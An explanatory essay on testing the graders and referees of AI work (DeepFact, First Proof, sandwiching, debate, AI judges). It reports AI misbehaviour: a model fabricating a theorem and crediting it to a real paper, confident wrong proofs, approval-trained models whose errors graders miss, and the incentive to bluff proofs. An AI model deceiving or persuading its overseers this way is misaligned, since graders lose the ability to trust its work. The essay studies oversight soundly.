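Graders can be tested with items whose answers the tester already knows. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) used such items to test specialists who were checking *deep research reports*, the long surveys that AI systems write after searching the literature. One report can contain hundreds of claims, and a difficult claim can take hours to check.

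The specialists were PhD students with first-author publications in the areas they checked. Each student wrote six research questions for AI systems to report on, then picked the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The test set covers 15 reports in five fields, from control theory to public health, which implies only about five specialists. The students labelled claims as supported, inconclusive or contradictory, and knew they had to pass a hidden test to receive full pay.

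The researchers made wrong items by altering real sentences from the reports, basing the changes on mistakes they had seen AI systems make when gathering, analysing and generalising from evidence. One alteration changed the frequency of antibiotic resistance genes in soil from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. Another credited each of two papers with the other's finding. A third changed persistence from one of several factors associated with language learners' listening scores to the primary factor. The researchers only had to confirm that each change had introduced an error, which is much easier than working out whether an arbitrary claim is true.

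The supported items were narrow claims with explicit citations, such as a single statistic. A language model and then a person checked that the cited source backed each claim.

Hidden items were meant to make up a quarter of each batch, with four wrong ones for every supported one. The final test set of 621 claims includes 143 hidden items, of which 120 are altered and 23 are supported. Working alone, the specialists reported high confidence but were right on 87 of the 143 hidden items (60.8%).

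Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a grader's expertise when most of the claims in the test are wrong. A grader who rejected every claim without reading it would have been right on 120 of the 143, or 84%, but would be useless in practice, since only 27% of the claims that the researchers hadn't altered were unsupported.

The paper doesn't report how many planted errors the specialists missed, which would be more useful to know, but its totals set limits on that number. If the specialists accepted all 23 sound claims, they caught 64 of the 120 planted errors and missed 47%. If they rejected all 23, they caught 87 and missed 28%. Either miss rate would be a poor result for people working in their own specialty.

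Both figures are based on the assumption that specialists got credit for rejecting a planted error whether they labeled it "inconclusive" or "contradictory". Huang and colleagues merged those labels into "unsupported" when they scored AI fact-checkers, but they don't say whether they did the same for the specialists. If they didn't, a specialist who chose "inconclusive" when the answer key had "contradictory" would have been marked wrong despite noticing a problem, and the true miss rate would be lower.

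The hidden items look sound. About a month after the study, the researchers showed the specialists each item and how it was made, and the specialists agreed with 99.3% of the recorded answers. This was much easier than finding the error, because they could now see the original sentence.

### Audit-then-score

Huang and colleagues then used AI systems to help the specialists correct their own labels. They call the procedure *audit-then-score*.

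1. Experts label the claims without help, which produces the first answer key.
2. An AI system, the *challenger*, checks the same claims. Wherever it disagrees with the key, it must submit a verdict and its evidence.
3. An expert compares this evidence with the case for the existing answer, and changes the key if the challenger's case is stronger.
4. The challenger gets its score only after these changes, on the revised key.

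The specialists did this three times, with a stronger challenger each time. Their accuracy on the hidden items rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then to about 86%, then to 90.9%. The three audits together took about a third of the total expert time, because the specialists had fewer disputes to settle in each successive audit.

One objection is that the experts have merely moved from judging whether a claim is plausible to judging which of two arguments is more plausible. A challenger that argues well for a false verdict could then put mistakes into the key. The hidden items can test this, because their answers were fixed before anyone argued about them. Converting the paper's percentages for the first audit into numbers of items gives:

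| Before the audit | Items | Expert right afterwards | Expert wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| Only the AI right | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Only the expert right | 23 | 19 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The specialists accepted 80% of the challenges that would have corrected them and 17% of those that would have misled them. If they had always deferred to the AI, they would have finished at 73%. So, at least on these items, they were not simply giving in to whichever side presented more evidence.

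The 17% comes from 4 cases out of 23, so the true figure could be between about 5% and 39%. It also comes from the weakest of the three challengers, and the paper doesn't give this breakdown for the other two. That challenger had not been trained to persuade these specialists. Wen and colleagues found that training a model for approval made its mistakes much harder to catch, and the same might happen if a developer rewarded a challenger for every accepted change.

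The hidden items are also claims on which evidence should outweigh rhetoric, since a specialist can open the cited paper and check whether the figure is one in 300 or one in 1,000. Some real claims in the reports were much vaguer, such as the claim that reinforcement learning is the most promising approach to scheduling construction projects under uncertainty. A specialist choosing between two arguments about that claim may well pick the better-written one, and success on the hidden items is weak evidence that they won't.

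In another small test by Huang and colleagues, their AI checker, DeepFact-Eval, disagreed with an existing dataset of scientific claims in 29 cases. For 17 of these, experts saw the dataset's evidence and the AI's evidence without knowing which was which. They could decide only ten, and sided with the AI in four. If the AI's evidence had been more persuasive than the dataset's, the experts would presumably have sided with it more often, though ten cases is a very small sample.

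The last row of the table is more worrying than the misled experts. After the first audit, the key was still wrong on 28 of the hidden items, including 16 where the specialist and the AI had both been wrong from the start. Audit-then-score can't correct these shared errors until a better challenger disputes them, a limitation of any audit that checks only disagreements. The 16 errors were discovered only because of the hidden items.

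The specialists may also have improved partly by becoming more suspicious. Since 84% of the hidden items were wrong, anyone who rejected more claims would tend to score better. A final accuracy of 90.9% means 130 right answers, which could be all 120 planted errors and only 10 of the 23 sound claims. A grader with those rates would be right on just 59% of a batch in which 27% of claims were wrong, as in the real reports. If the 130 instead included all 23 sound claims, the figure would be 97%. The true figure is probably closer to 97%, because 73% of the unaltered claims were accepted in the final key, and graders who rejected more than half of all sound claims could hardly have accepted so many. Separate accuracy figures for planted errors and sound claims would have settled this.

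The resulting benchmark is less convincing as a way to rank AI fact-checkers. DeepFact-Eval scored 83.4% on it, against 69.1% for the best rival. But DeepFact-Eval had also been the challenger in the last two audits, so the answer key was partly based on evidence it had supplied, which is a form of incorporation bias. Huang and colleagues gave the rivals no new chance to dispute the key before scoring them, because none had done better than DeepFact-Eval on the hidden items. Supplying evidence for the key didn't guarantee a good score, since SmolAgents, the challenger in the first audit, scored only 68.8%. A ranking based on the hidden items alone would avoid that bias.

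### How many hidden items are enough?

A perfect record on a short test proves less than most people expect. If a grader misses a share m of all errors, the chance of catching n planted errors in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that a perfect record leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. For 30 planted errors,

(1 − m)³⁰ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

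A grader who catches all 30 planted errors could still be missing almost one error in ten. The upper limit on the share of errors missed is roughly 3 divided by the number of planted errors.

| Planted errors, all caught | Highest miss rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

If the grader misses three of the 30 planted errors, the true miss rate could be as high as 24%. Showing that graders miss fewer than 1% of errors requires about 300 planted errors and no misses, which means about 300 hours of expert work if each one takes an hour to check.

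The same calculation applies to sound items, because a grader can also fail by rejecting correct outputs. DeepFact's 23 supported items are too few to measure this well. Even if the specialists had accepted all 23, they might still reject 12% of similar sound claims. With about five specialists, each saw around 29 hidden items, fewer than five of them sound, so the test can't reliably rank the specialists.

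The formula also assumes that items are independent. Ten altered statistics from the same report are not independent, because a grader who looks up one will probably look up the rest. Huang and colleagues therefore estimated their uncertainty by resampling whole reports instead of single claims. This gave a 95% interval of 1.4 to 7.9 points for the last audit's 4.9-point improvement in accuracy.

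### Planted mistakes and real ones

These calculations cover only planted errors. Collins's objection to artificial test signals applies to them, because a grader may find an AI system's own errors easier or harder to catch than planted ones.

Huang and colleagues based their alterations on real mistakes, and some of the real mistakes in the reports look like those alterations. One report stated that a 2024 trial had found that 75% of American participants preferred an injection to daily pills for preventing HIV. The trial wasn't due to finish until December 2025, and the press release the report cited didn't mention it. This mistake is much like the planted error that credited a finding to the wrong paper.

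But planted errors needn't be as easy to catch as an AI system's own errors, even when they are of similar types. When someone alters one sentence, the rest of the report still fits the original, so an attentive reader may notice the clash. In two of the three examples that the researchers print, the altered sentence has also lost the original's web link, which could have given it away. Planted errors can also be harder to catch, because they sit in sentences about real studies with believable details, while an AI system sometimes makes obvious mistakes. Planting errors also raised the share of wrong claims in the test set from 27% to about 41%, and graders who keep finding mistakes may stay more alert than they would in ordinary work.

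*DeepFact* makes no direct comparison, because nobody knew independently which of the real claims were wrong. But Wen and colleagues' graders accepted far more of a model's wrong answers after approval training than before. If the miss rate can change that much between two versions of one model, the miss rate on errors a researcher wrote can't be a safe guide to either version.

If planted errors are easier to catch than real ones, graders will miss real errors at least as often as planted ones. A grader who does badly on planted errors can therefore safely be ruled out, but doing well on them is much weaker evidence that a grader can catch real ones. So DeepFact's result for unassisted specialists holds up fairly well even if its planted errors were too easy, while the 90.9% figure is less secure.

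Wen and colleagues tested graders on the model's own mistakes, using questions with known answers. This works wherever such questions exist, but graders who will judge open-ended research have to be tested on something simpler. Evaluators can also save the system's real mistakes that came to light later, such as a program that crashed after reviewers approved it, and hide them in the next batch for graders who haven't heard about them. The collection will lack mistakes that nobody caught, though, and those may be the hardest to spot.

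It makes sense to test graders on both planted errors and saved real ones, and compare the results. If graders miss both at about the same rate, the evaluator has some reason to rely on planted errors, which are easier to produce and can cover types of mistake that nobody has yet caught in real outputs. Evaluators have to repeat the comparison for each new system.

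## What does blind expert refereeing add?

Graders who pass every test of their competence can still produce a misleading result if the developer runs the system, picks the outputs they see and tells them whose work they are grading. Academic journals have long dealt with a version of this problem through *blind* refereeing, in which an editor sends each paper to specialists, called referees, who check it in detail without being told the author's name. First Proof, a project that research mathematicians started in 2026, now uses blind refereeing for proofs written by AI systems.

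The project has held three rounds of ten problems, each round under stricter rules than the last. The problems come from mathematicians who solved them during their own research but haven't published the solutions. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos write in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches* that each proof is kept private. The organisers therefore know each problem has been solved, and an AI system can't have memorised the solution from a journal.

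### February: participants run their own systems

On 5 February, eleven mathematicians posted ten problems and gave anyone a week to try them with their own systems. The organisers then released their solutions and left people to argue on a message board about which submissions were right.

The organisers had also tried the problems on AI models. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the models wrote a confident proof for every problem, but only two were correct. One of these, for problem 9, turned out to be nearly identical to an existing proof. An archived copy of the website of problem 1's author also contained a proof sketch, but the models failed to fill in the gaps.

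OpenAI used an unreleased model. On 14 February its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that, based on feedback from experts, six of the model's ten solutions had "a high chance of being correct". These were for problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. Six days later, OpenAI said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five had a high chance of being correct. The organisers' official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians had led it to believe that its proof for problem 2 was wrong.

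So at least one wrong proof got past the experts OpenAI consulted, and people outside the company found the problem within a week. The outsiders were also just reading the proof, but the organisers had a correct solution to compare it with, and OpenAI had not chosen them.

The remaining five claims can't be turned into a reliability figure. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented, and for some problems picked the best of several attempts. Picking the attempt that looks best raises the approval rate whether or not it raises the share of correct proofs. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was not a properly controlled evaluation. The organisers found some submissions nearly impossible to check and often couldn't tell how much a person had helped, according to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*.

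### June: the organisers take over

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, in which the organisers ran the systems and recruited referees.

1. Each contributor wrote a solution of at most eight pages, and another specialist refereed it.
2. Contributors tried their problems on several AI models, under terms that stopped the providers from keeping the data. The organisers dropped two problems because the answers followed quickly from existing papers.
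3. The organisers ran four AI systems on their own cloud account. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt at each problem, with no human help.
4. They gave the solutions random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and assigned each one to two or three of 30 specialists.
5. The referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit only for rejection. The editors then settled on one verdict.

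A technical failure left one system without an answer to problem 6, so the referees had 39 solutions to grade. The editors rated five as essentially flawless and 12 as needing minor revisions, and counted both groups as passes. Three needed major revisions, and the editors rejected the other 19. Between them, the systems solved seven problems. The best, ProofCouncil, from a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a system from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) each solved five, and one from Princeton solved one.

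Seven out of ten is a fair count of the problems that at least one of these systems could solve. But 22 of the 39 proofs failed, and someone who received them all without the referees' verdicts would not have been told which ones.

Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reports that this was the first test to combine research-level problems, answers absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The headline goes too far, because no human took the test. The contributors had already solved all ten problems, some after months of work, because the organisers accepted only solved ones. A geometer given 24 hours to solve the problem on von Neumann algebras would probably have scored zero.

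### What the referees caught

Abouzaid and colleagues report that the AI solutions tended to cover routine steps in meticulous detail and skip over the hardest ones. A solution might justify a key step by "standard arguments", or by citing a paper that didn't contain the result. This pattern will mislead a reader who judges a proof by its general care, because most of the pages are careful.

The clearest case is ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to problem 4, which Larry Guth of MIT had contributed. The model made up a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem, attributed it to one of Guth's own papers, and deduced the desired result from it in a few easy steps. All three referees noticed the fabrication.

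Its answer to problem 5, about the long-run behaviour of a random process, contained a subtler error, which Abouzaid and colleagues think a non-specialist would have had trouble finding. The answer cited a real result but stated that it holds everywhere, when it holds only *almost everywhere*, which allows exceptions on a set of measure zero. Those exceptions were the whole difficulty of the problem.

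ProofCouncil solved the same problem differently from the contributors and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated its solution essentially flawless. A grader who compared each step with the contributors' solution might have failed it, so the referees did more than check it against a reference answer.

The referees also passed proofs they disliked. The organisers had told them that a correct and comprehensible solution couldn't fall below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations were. Several solutions to problem 2 followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. They matched it line by line in places and didn't credit him for the argument. The referees thought this would probably get a human's paper rejected, but three of the solutions passed because the mathematics was right. They also rejected a solution to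 problem 8 that they found lucid and readable, because it lacked the crucial step. These cases are good evidence that the referees could separate correctness from presentation, which the evaluators in Oliveira and colleagues' chatbot study often failed to do.

### Where the referees had to use judgement

A flawed proof passed if referees thought it needed minor revisions rather than major ones. The organisers told referees to ask themselves whether they would trust a specialist to fix the error without anyone checking the fix. This rule is sensible, but referees have to predict how a correction that nobody has written would turn out. Some solutions were borderline, which is why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system's score as six or seven.

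Problem 3 was also awkward to referee, because nobody knows the complete answer and the referees had to decide how much of an answer was enough. It asked for which values of a probability *p* a certain inequality always holds. The contributors had proved it for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶, but suspect that it holds up to 1/3. ProofCouncil missed their result and proved the inequality for other values, including a family that appeared to be new. All three referees recommended minor revisions, so the solution passed.

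Abouzaid and colleagues don't calculate how often the referees disagreed. According to the editors' summaries, the referees were unanimous on at least 21 of the 39 solutions and split on two, both by ProofCouncil. Neither split affected whether the solution passed. On problem 1, which passed, one referee called the solution essentially flawless and the other wanted minor revisions. On problem 8, which failed, the referees debated whether to ask for major revisions or reject the solution. The summaries don't give every referee's recommendation on the other solutions.

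The referees seem to have agreed much more than the lawyers in AIReg-Bench did, but their verdicts weren't fully independent. They met in person for two days and could ask one another mathematical questions, though only for clarification. The contributors had also suggested the referees, so some probably shared a background.

### October: a price for wrong proofs

If a test counts only correct answers, a system loses nothing by submitting a proof it has no confidence in. In the October round, a wrong proof earned a negative score. First Proof (2026) explains that this was meant to make systems give no answer instead of a wrong one.

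Suppose a correct proof earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and no answer scores 0. A system whose proof has a probability *p* of being correct can expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

points from submitting it. That is positive only if *p* is above one half, so the system should stay silent when its proof is more likely wrong than right.

About 30 referees graded the anonymised solutions, scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the results on a scale from −1 to 1, where a score of at least 0.5 counts as correct. The last column below uses the example's simpler scoring, so it isn't the official total.

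| System | Correct | Submitted but not correct | No answer | Simplified score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 1 | 0 | +8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 | +4 |
| MerLean | 4 | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| Siege | 3 | 2 | 5 | +1 |
| Humanize | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

Siege, which Anthropic supplied, solved fewer problems than MerLean but ranks higher because it abstained on five. A mathematician might well prefer it, since checking a wrong proof can take days. But two of the five proofs Siege submitted were incorrect, so abstaining on some problems didn't make its other answers safe to trust.

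The penalty deters bluffing only if referees reject more than half of the wrong proofs. If they accept a share *f* of them, a system that submits a proof it knows to be wrong can expect *f* − (1 − *f*) = 2*f* − 1 points, which is positive when *f* is above one half. Wen and colleagues' graders accepted 70% of the wrong answers from one of their trained models, so under this rule that model would have gained an average of 0.4 points per wrong answer. Specialist referees presumably accept far fewer, but First Proof hasn't measured how many.

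The way the organisers announced the results also doesn't match the scoring rule. The headline of their press release gives the number of problems solved, "up to 9/10", and wrong proofs don't lower that number. A developer who mainly wants a good headline still has an incentive to submit ten proofs.

### Three rounds, three different tests

It is tempting to put the rounds on one chart and read off a rate of progress, but too much changed between them.

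| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | Participants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Longest contributor's proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who judged correctness | Informal discussion | Two or three referees per solution | About 30 referees in all |
| Cost of a wrong proof | None | None | Negative score |
| Best verified score | None | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

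The problems were new each time, and nobody knows whether October's were harder. ProofCouncil also replaced its main model, GPT-5.5 Pro, with newer ones. Ten problems are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If October's problems were a random sample of similar ones, nine correct answers out of ten would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%, and seven with anything from 35% to 93%.

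Even the size of the improvement depends on how the June round is scored. First Proof reports that ProofCouncil solved two more problems than in June, which implies a June score of seven, but the editors' verdicts give it six. The organisers may have credited it with problem 6, which they thought it might well have solved if errors at OpenAI's end hadn't stopped it from producing any output. Comparing systems within a round is safer, because they all faced the same problems and the same pool of referees.

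Jiang and colleagues, who work mostly at UCLA, ran a new system on the June problems after they were published. They recorded a pass on all ten, although an AI verifier accepted nine of the solutions and the tenth was a partial result. They warn that such results are not equivalent to expert validation. The organisers publish their referee reports, so other researchers can also use them to test AI graders.

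### Which parts of the circle remain

The animal names stop a referee from favouring a well-known company, as long as the writing doesn't reveal which system produced it, but they don't hide that every solution came from an AI system. A referee who expects AI proofs to be wrong may read them more harshly than a colleague's, and one who is impressed by the technology may read them more leniently. METR avoided this bias in its study of code changes by mixing in human work.

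Running the systems centrally stops developers from choosing their best attempts, though they still choose whether to enter. OpenAI was the only large company to enter in June. The rules also excluded unreleased models, so the results don't show what the most capable systems could do.

A system can't have memorised the exact answer to an unpublished problem, but a similar answer may be in print. Schwartz knew this when he chose his problem. He wanted to see whether a system could recognise that his paper was relevant and adapt its argument to a different setting, and three systems did. That is an achievement, but it is weaker evidence of how systems would perform on problems that resemble nothing in the literature. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from published work.

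None of these measures would reveal a mistake that every referee missed. If each of three referees had a 20% chance of overlooking a gap, and their oversights were independent, all three would overlook it 0.8% of the time. If they had all learned to treat that step as obvious, the figure could be close to 20%. Journal referees have much more time but can still all miss the same mistake, which is probably how the misstated theorems that Browning and colleagues found got into the *Annals of Mathematics*. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, the journal's referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and couldn't certify all of it. Hales then looked for a way to check it by computer.

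First Proof could measure part of this weakness with little extra work. The organisers hold a refereed human proof of every problem. They could rewrite some of these proofs in the style of an AI system, make one step wrong in half of them, and send them to the referees under animal names alongside the other submissions. The true and false positive rates could then be calculated from the referees' verdicts, at least for that kind of error.

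Refereeing takes a lot of expert time, so adding many such items would be hard. In June, 30 specialists met for two days to grade 39 solutions, about a day and a half of work per solution. Once the organisers have published the solutions, they also need ten new problems for the next round.

### Blind comparison without proofs

Most professional work has no equivalent of a proof. OpenAI's 2025 benchmark GDPval covers tasks from dozens of occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced people from the relevant occupation compare an AI system's work with a human professional's, without being told which is which, and say which they prefer.

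GDPval's blinding gives it one advantage over First Proof, since graders aren't told whether a person or a machine did the work. But its result is a preference, and only the experts' opinions determine whether the preferred legal brief is better. In First Proof, the referees rejected UCLA's solution to problem 3 after constructing an explicit counterexample to one of its lemmas. Anyone can check a counterexample, so it would have settled the matter even if the other referees had admired the proof. A lawyer grading for GDPval can sometimes do something similar, such as showing that a case cited in a brief doesn't exist, but if the dispute is over which brief would persuade a judge, the lawyer can only offer another opinion.

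## Do AI assistants, AI debates and AI judges break the circle?

When graders can't tell whether an output is right, an evaluator can give them an AI assistant, have two AI systems debate the answer for them, or replace them with an AI judge. All three can make grading easier. But a system that can explain a mistake to a grader can also persuade the grader to accept one, and the grader may feel equally well informed in both cases.

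### Help from a system nobody trusts yet

In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test whether such help works. It is called *sandwiching* because the AI system's ability lies between that of two groups of people.

1. Researchers choose a task on which an AI system is better than most people but worse than experts.
2. People who aren't experts use the system to do the task as well as they can. They get no advice or written material from the experts.
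3. The experts score the results.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a simplified version that used answer keys instead of experts. One task used MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. The other used QuALITY, the reading questions that Wen and colleagues later used, and gave participants five minutes for a story of about 5,000 words. Participants could chat with the model as they liked before choosing one of four answers.

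| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than both people alone and the model alone. The results come from only four people per task and 100 questions per condition. Bowman and colleagues dropped a fifth person from each group for scoring higher unaided than the model. This fits the study's design but removes the people the model was least likely to help.

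This check is independent because of the withheld answers, not because of the model's help. With that help, participants' average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on the exam questions and from 38% to 75% on the stories. Without an answer key, the researchers could have reported only that people felt much surer. On 84 of the exam questions, the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. About 16 were wrong, and the participants' own judgements would not have revealed which.

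The researchers weakened this independence somewhat by showing participants the correct answer after each question. A person supervising an AI system on unsolved problems would never get that feedback. The feedback doesn't seem to have mattered much here, since accuracy improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

Participants benefited most from the model when they could check its answers. On the stories, they asked it for a quotation and then looked for it in the text. On the exam questions, with nothing to look things up in, they asked about each option separately, restarting the conversation each time, to see whether its answers conflicted. Asking again can expose an inconsistent model, but a model that has learned something false will repeat it every time. Participants sometimes accepted false claims because they sounded confident and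 plausible.

Wen and colleagues' graders, who did badly on the same collection of stories, couldn't question the model. They also had less time and used different models, so the comparison doesn't prove that being able to ask questions made the difference. Bowman and colleagues do cite an earlier study by Bansal and others that also suggests it matters. In that study, explanations that people couldn't question generally made them trust an AI system too much, which made the person and the system less accurate together.

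Sandwiching is meant to find methods that will still work when no expert can score the results. An evaluator who uses such a method without expert scoring has to assume it won't fail once the system knows more than the experts, and a sandwiching experiment can't test that assumption.

### Two systems arguing

Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, gives the grader an opponent for the system as well as an advocate.

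1. A model proposes an answer to a question.
2. One copy of the model argues for the answer and another argues against it. Each can attack the other's arguments.
3. A person who knows less than the model reads both sides and chooses an answer.
4. During training, a copy earns a reward when the person chooses its side.

One side is therefore under pressure to argue as well as it can for something false. Bowman and colleagues explain that this is deliberate, because it brings out the strongest arguments on both sides. The method relies on false claims being easier to expose than to defend. A judge who would never have found the gap in an argument may recognise it once the opponent points it out.

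Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Judges answered questions about a story from the QuALITY dataset that only the debaters could read. With debate, human judges' accuracy rose from 60% to 88% and AI judges' from 48% to 76%. Software marked the quotations that really appeared in the story, so judges could tell if a debater invented evidence, as Wen and colleagues' models had. A debater could still quote a real sentence misleadingly, but its opponent could then quote the sentence that followed.

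In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues tried more kinds of task, including mathematics and programming, with language models as the judges. Debate always worked better than *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for an answer assigned to it at random. When the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, debate also worked better than letting the judge answer alone. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, the results of that second comparison were mixed.

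Much of debate's benefit in these trials may therefore have come from showing judges parts of a text they didn't have. This is useful to someone with no time to read a long contract, but less relevant to a mathematician who has the whole proof and can't tell whether a particular step follows.

Debate fails when the wrong side argues better, which can happen even between equally skilled debaters. A false claim may take one sentence to state and ten pages to refute, and a judge who doesn't finish reading the refutation will go by who sounded more sensible. The risk is greater if the sides are unequal. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had been more persuasive than champion debaters. They weren't testing debate as a way of grading, but their result is a good reason not to rely on a human expert alone to answer an AI system's arguments.

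In a simpler arrangement, a model lists the faults in an output and the grader decides whether they are real. This works well if the fault is specific. In the First Proof round in June, a referee who had been given the counterexample to UCLA's lemma could have checked it without having to think of it. But a model trained for approval may learn to make convincing but wrong criticisms. In the *DeepFact* study, the specialists sometimes accepted a model's wrong challenges to their labels.

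### AI judges and the questions they can't answer

An AI judge still depends on the human ratings that developers use to validate it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that judges trained on people's evaluations inherit the biases and inconsistencies in them. The same limit applies to a judge that developers only select for its agreement with people. A judge that agreed perfectly with Wen and colleagues' graders would have accepted most of the trained reading model's wrong answers, as they did.

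Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, compared AI judges with experts on correctness alone. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with model answers, each of which took about an hour to create and check. The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a popular benchmark with reference answers written by GPT-4. They found that 15 of those 40 reference answers were wrong or badly reasoned, and rewrote them. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each answer.

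Five of the models then acted as judges. In one task, a judge had to tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. It had either no reference answer, its own answer as the reference, or a human expert's. The team measured the judges' agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Had it answered the question correctly itself? | No reference | Its own answer | Expert's answer |
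|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

The judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves, and Phi 4 did no better than chance. Giving the judges their own answers to work from generally made their judgments of these questions worse. Giving them an expert's answer fixed most of the problem, and even Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could judge better with an expert's answer than GPT-4o could without one.

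These figures probably overstate the value of the expert references a little. The people who graded the answers saw the same references, and for the finance questions they belonged to the team that had written them. If a reference contained a mistake, the graders and the AI judge could have agreed because both followed it. But a further test suggests that the correctness of the reference matters most. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, using its own human-verified answers as references gave a kappa of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for the experts' answers and 0.46 for no reference. References that the team had deliberately made wrong gave 0.21, much lower than using no reference.

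The models in this study are old, and a current judge would be able to answer many more of the questions. That helps an evaluator grade routine work. It helps much less with a new system that may be better than any available judge, because the evaluator most needs to grade that system on hard questions, which the judge is least likely to be able to answer.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

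A common remedy is to use an AI judge from another company, or a panel of several judges. This works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time on average. Models that picked among the three wrong options at random would agree a third of the time. On another leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

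An AI judge that uses its own answers as the key can overrate weaker systems and underrate stronger ones. Suppose the judge is right on 800 of 1,000 questions, a weaker system is right on 600, and both are right on 540. Both are then wrong on 140. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge accepts 540 + 84 = 624 answers, 24 more than the system got right. Now suppose a stronger system is right on 900 questions, with both right on 760 and both wrong on 60. At the same 60% rate, the judge accepts 760 + 36 = 796, which understates the system's accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Kim and colleagues found in real data that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially related ones, and underrated stronger models.

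Plain agreement is a misleading measure of how alike two models are, because good models agree simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%. They will pick the same wrong option on a third of that 4%, so their chance agreement is about 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity score is (75 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or 0.28. A score of 0 means they are no more alike than their accuracy implies. The full version of the score uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options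 still count as similar.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from a large set of other models, without reference answers. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the team controlled for those models' accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B judged the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama 51%. Excluding models from the judge's own company would not remove this bias, because it extends to any model that makes similar mistakes. The team also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. They haven't shown that similarity causes the higher scores, which would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

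Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated what shared errors cost a panel. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges for the purpose of estimating an average error rate. Their panel ran five small models with two kinds of instructions, which made ten judges with a correlation of 0.206, so it was worth 10 / 2.85, or about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, had a correlation of 0.56 and were worth 1.4.

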